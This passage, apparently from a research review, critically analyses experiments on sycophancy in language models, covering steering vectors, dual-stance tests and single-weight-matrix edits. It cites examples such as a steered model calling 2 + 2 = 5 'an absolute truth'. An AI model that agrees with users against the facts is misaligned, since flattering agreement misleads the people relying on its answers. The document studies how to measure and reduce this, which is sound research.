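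One commenter suggested that the vector might only change how much the model uses context from before the last 10 to 20 tokens. The question comes at the end of the prompt, after the user's biography, so ignoring the biography would generally improve the answer. Rimsky thought this unlikely because, in unsteered runs, activations associated with words such as "truth" and "honesty" lay far towards the negative end of the vector, and those for "sycophancy" and "agree" far towards the positive end. Adding the vector also made the model more likely to say that it preferred sounding nice to being correct.

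Her evidence links the vector to agreement and honesty as topics, not to accurate answers. A better reply to the commenter is that TruthfulQA's questions come without a biography, so ignoring one can't explain the higher scores. The objection is harder to dismiss for prompts in which users describe themselves or state an opinion.

In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Rimsky repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, the version trained as an assistant. Claude 2 and GPT-4 each scored the model's answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores again fell as she added more of the vector. When steered at one layer, the model called 2 + 2 = 5 "an absolute truth".

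However, subtracting the vector sometimes caused factual errors because it also made the model more disagreeable. In her example, the question is whether all positive numbers are positive. The model answered yes with the vector added and no with it subtracted. It also answered no without steering, so subtraction didn't cause this error. Pushing the model towards sycophancy corrected the answer, as we would expect if the vector partly controls whether the model says yes or no.

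### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) broadens the commenter's point about context, arguing that factual sycophancy is one result of a general tendency to revise answers in response to information in the prompt. The researchers removed weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to suppress sycophancy. They scored each weight on how much its removal should reduce sycophancy and how much it should disturb behaviours they wanted to keep, and they did not remove the weights that scored highest on disturbance. They conclude that sycophancy and in-context updating rely on some of the same weights.

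*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses two-turn conversations to test separately whether a model resists unsupported pressure from the user and whether it accepts genuine evidence. Ideally, an intervention would make the model do both, but existing methods, both during training and while the model runs, often improved one behaviour and worsened the other. The steering directions for sycophancy and rational updating were positively aligned, so steering a model away from sycophancy would tend to steer it away from rational updating as well.

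The researchers also tried orthogonalised steering, which removes the part that one direction shares with another. On TruthfulQA, this made the models somewhat more selective, mainly when applied to attention heads, but the gains were modest and varied by model. A vector that makes a model ignore unsupported claims may therefore also make it ignore good corrections, so the model's accuracy could rise or fall depending on how often users are right.

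### Agreement with both sides

Another reader of Rimsky's first post asked whether subtracting the vector would make the model give liberals and conservatives the same answer or contradict them both. One of Rimsky's examples shows why this is hard to judge from a user with only one of the opposing views. A soldier says that military service teaches important skills and asks whether it should be compulsory. With the vector subtracted, the model opposes compulsory service, which could be its usual answer or a reaction against the soldier's view.

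Buchan's dual-stance evaluation tests for sycophancy directly by having the user take each side of a topic in separate conversations. Llama-3-8B plays a friend in a casual conversation and has to begin each reply with yes or no. Buchan used 25 topics, including matters of taste, common misconceptions and settled facts, and collected 20 replies for each side. He classified seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

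He then steered the model from agreement towards disagreement. At half the main steering strength, the model agreed with 33% of the claims on sycophantic topics and 78% of the correct claims about settled facts. At full strength, the figures were 9% and 72%. The effects on the two kinds of claim differed by 75 points with the real direction, but by only 7 points with a random one.

Buchan concludes that the results support the hypothesis that the vector reduces all agreement, not only sycophantic agreement, by amounts that depend on the topic. The effect on a topic had a correlation of 0.88 with the lower of the model's rates of agreement with two opposing views before steering. The same relation predicted the effect on 12 new topics, with a correlation of 0.84. Zoos were an exception, because the model usually agreed both that they are unethical and that they are ethical, but steering changed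 its replies by 24 points instead of the predicted 72.

A single push towards "no" could still explain most of this pattern if the model agrees more firmly with facts than with matters of taste. Suppose that steering lowers the log odds of "yes" by 5 on every topic:

| Log odds before steering | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 12% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95% |

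Twenty replies are too few to reliably distinguish the two starting points, because a model with a 95% chance of answering "yes" would do so 20 times in a row about a third of the time. Buchan matched the two groups of claims by how often the model agreed, which doesn't measure how firmly it agreed. He acknowledges that his measure may reflect shallow agreement rather than sycophancy.

The result for one of Buchan's factual claims supports this explanation. Before steering, the model agreed only 55% of the time that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time. Buchan appears to have left this claim out when he compared equally accepted claims and found a 14% reduction for correct ones. Across all six correct claims, the reduction was 20%. These figures imply that agreement with the dinosaur claim fell by roughly 40 to 50 points. Recording the probabilities of "yes" and "no", not just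 the replies, would show whether firmness explains the rest.

On three topics of taste, the model agreed with 93% of the claims when it played a friend, 5% when the prompt gave it no role, and 2% when it played an expert. Steering lowered agreement on these topics, but because the model normally declined to endorse either side, the drop could mean that steering removed its deference or that it made the model disagree more.

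Without the role, steering at half strength reduced agreement with three correct factual claims from 100% to 70%, while with the role agreement fell only to 97%. Each figure comes from 30 replies, but a vector that favoured truth or reduced the user's influence shouldn't make a model reject facts it otherwise accepts. Buchan's vector is therefore best described as a general tendency to disagree. This finding rests on one model, because similar steering on Mistral-7B reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a meaningful comparison.

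Other vectors may be more selective. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used vectors made for general role-playing to steer two models towards personas marked by doubt or scrutiny. These vectors reduced sycophancy while preserving accuracy when the user was right, unlike a standard vector made from sycophantic and honest replies. The directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues used were also fairly selective.

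### Readable and steerable

Buchan's steering vector affected both sycophantic and factual agreement, even though the model's activations distinguish between them. For each kind of agreement, he took the ten directions along which the activations varied most, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the two sets captured almost equal shares of the steering vector, 31% for sycophantic agreement and 33% for factual agreement. He concludes that a distinction may be readable from activations without being "writable" through them.

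His method for making the vector may explain much of this. Suppose the average activation is *m* + *g* + *s* when the model agrees sycophantically, *m* + *g* + *f* when it agrees with a fact, and *m* − *g* when it disagrees. If the two kinds of agreement are equally common, then

agreement − disagreement = 2g + ½(s + f)

Subtracting this vector weakens *s* and *f* equally. A probe along *s* − *f* could separate the two kinds of agreement, but the steering vector can't, because it captures only what they have in common. Steering along *s* − *f* would be a fairer test of whether steering can target the distinction. Buchan limits his claim to the kind of intervention he used.

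He offers two explanations for why steering affected the two kinds of agreement so differently. The difference might lie in a few attention heads, whose signals become diluted in the residual stream, or it might develop as the model writes its reply. Steering individual heads should separate the two kinds in the first case but not in the second. Steering worked better on heads in both *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* and the experiments with orthogonalised steering, which gives the first explanation some indirect support.

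Activations can also differ in ways that barely appear in a model's text. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. This separation doesn't show that steering could change one mode without affecting the others.

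Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction would make a good truth probe. Steering along a general disagreement direction can make a model less sycophantic, but a probe along that direction would have the same blind spot as any agreement probe.

### One weight matrix

Instead of adding a vector while the model runs, Noël edited the single MLP weight matrix to which he traces sycophancy in *Belief Without Justification*. Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of simpler parts:

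W = σ₁b₁a₁ᵀ + σ₂b₂a₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the matrix measures how far the input lies along a direction *a* and writes a corresponding amount along a direction *b*. Its strength is σ, which is largest for the first part. Noël compressed this first part, which reduces its effect on everything the layer processes.

Noël tested eleven assistant models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from six architecture families. In ten of them, compression reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the same part increased sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3. He had predicted from its weights that compliance would be spread across many parts and that the edit would fail. Buchan's difficulty steering a Mistral model is consistent with this, although he used a different method.

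In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël selected the layer from the weights alone, without comparing sycophantic and honest texts. Buchan may have built the wrong contrast into the vector. Noël's method avoids that problem, but it doesn't identify what the dominant part represents. It could represent the user's stance, a general tendency to agree, or a mixture of several features.

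The sycophancy rate comes from forced choices, so its meaning depends on the questions. If the user is always wrong, a truthful model should never choose the user's answer. If neither of two options is correct and users are evenly divided between them, a model that ignored users' opinions would still agree with them about half the time. A 77-point fall must leave the rate at 23% or below. A rate that low would be an improvement on the first kind of question, but on the second it would mean the model had started to contradict users.

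These reductions in sycophancy don't establish that the edited models became more factually accurate. Strong compression also affected the models' other capabilities, and Noël uses the weights to estimate how large an edit is safe. On Google's Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, but that doesn't show that the model would still agree with users who are right. The edits could have reduced the user's influence or made the models disagree more in general.

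If truthfulness and compliance compete in the same weights, as Noël argues, weakening compliance should also make the model more accurate, even when no user gives an opinion. Rimsky's vector had roughly this effect on TruthfulQA. However, the intervention in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* changed deference with little effect on accuracy, as did the one in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* for Gemma-2-2B. Both experiments changed attention heads, so they don't rule out competition within the MLP matrix that Noël edited.
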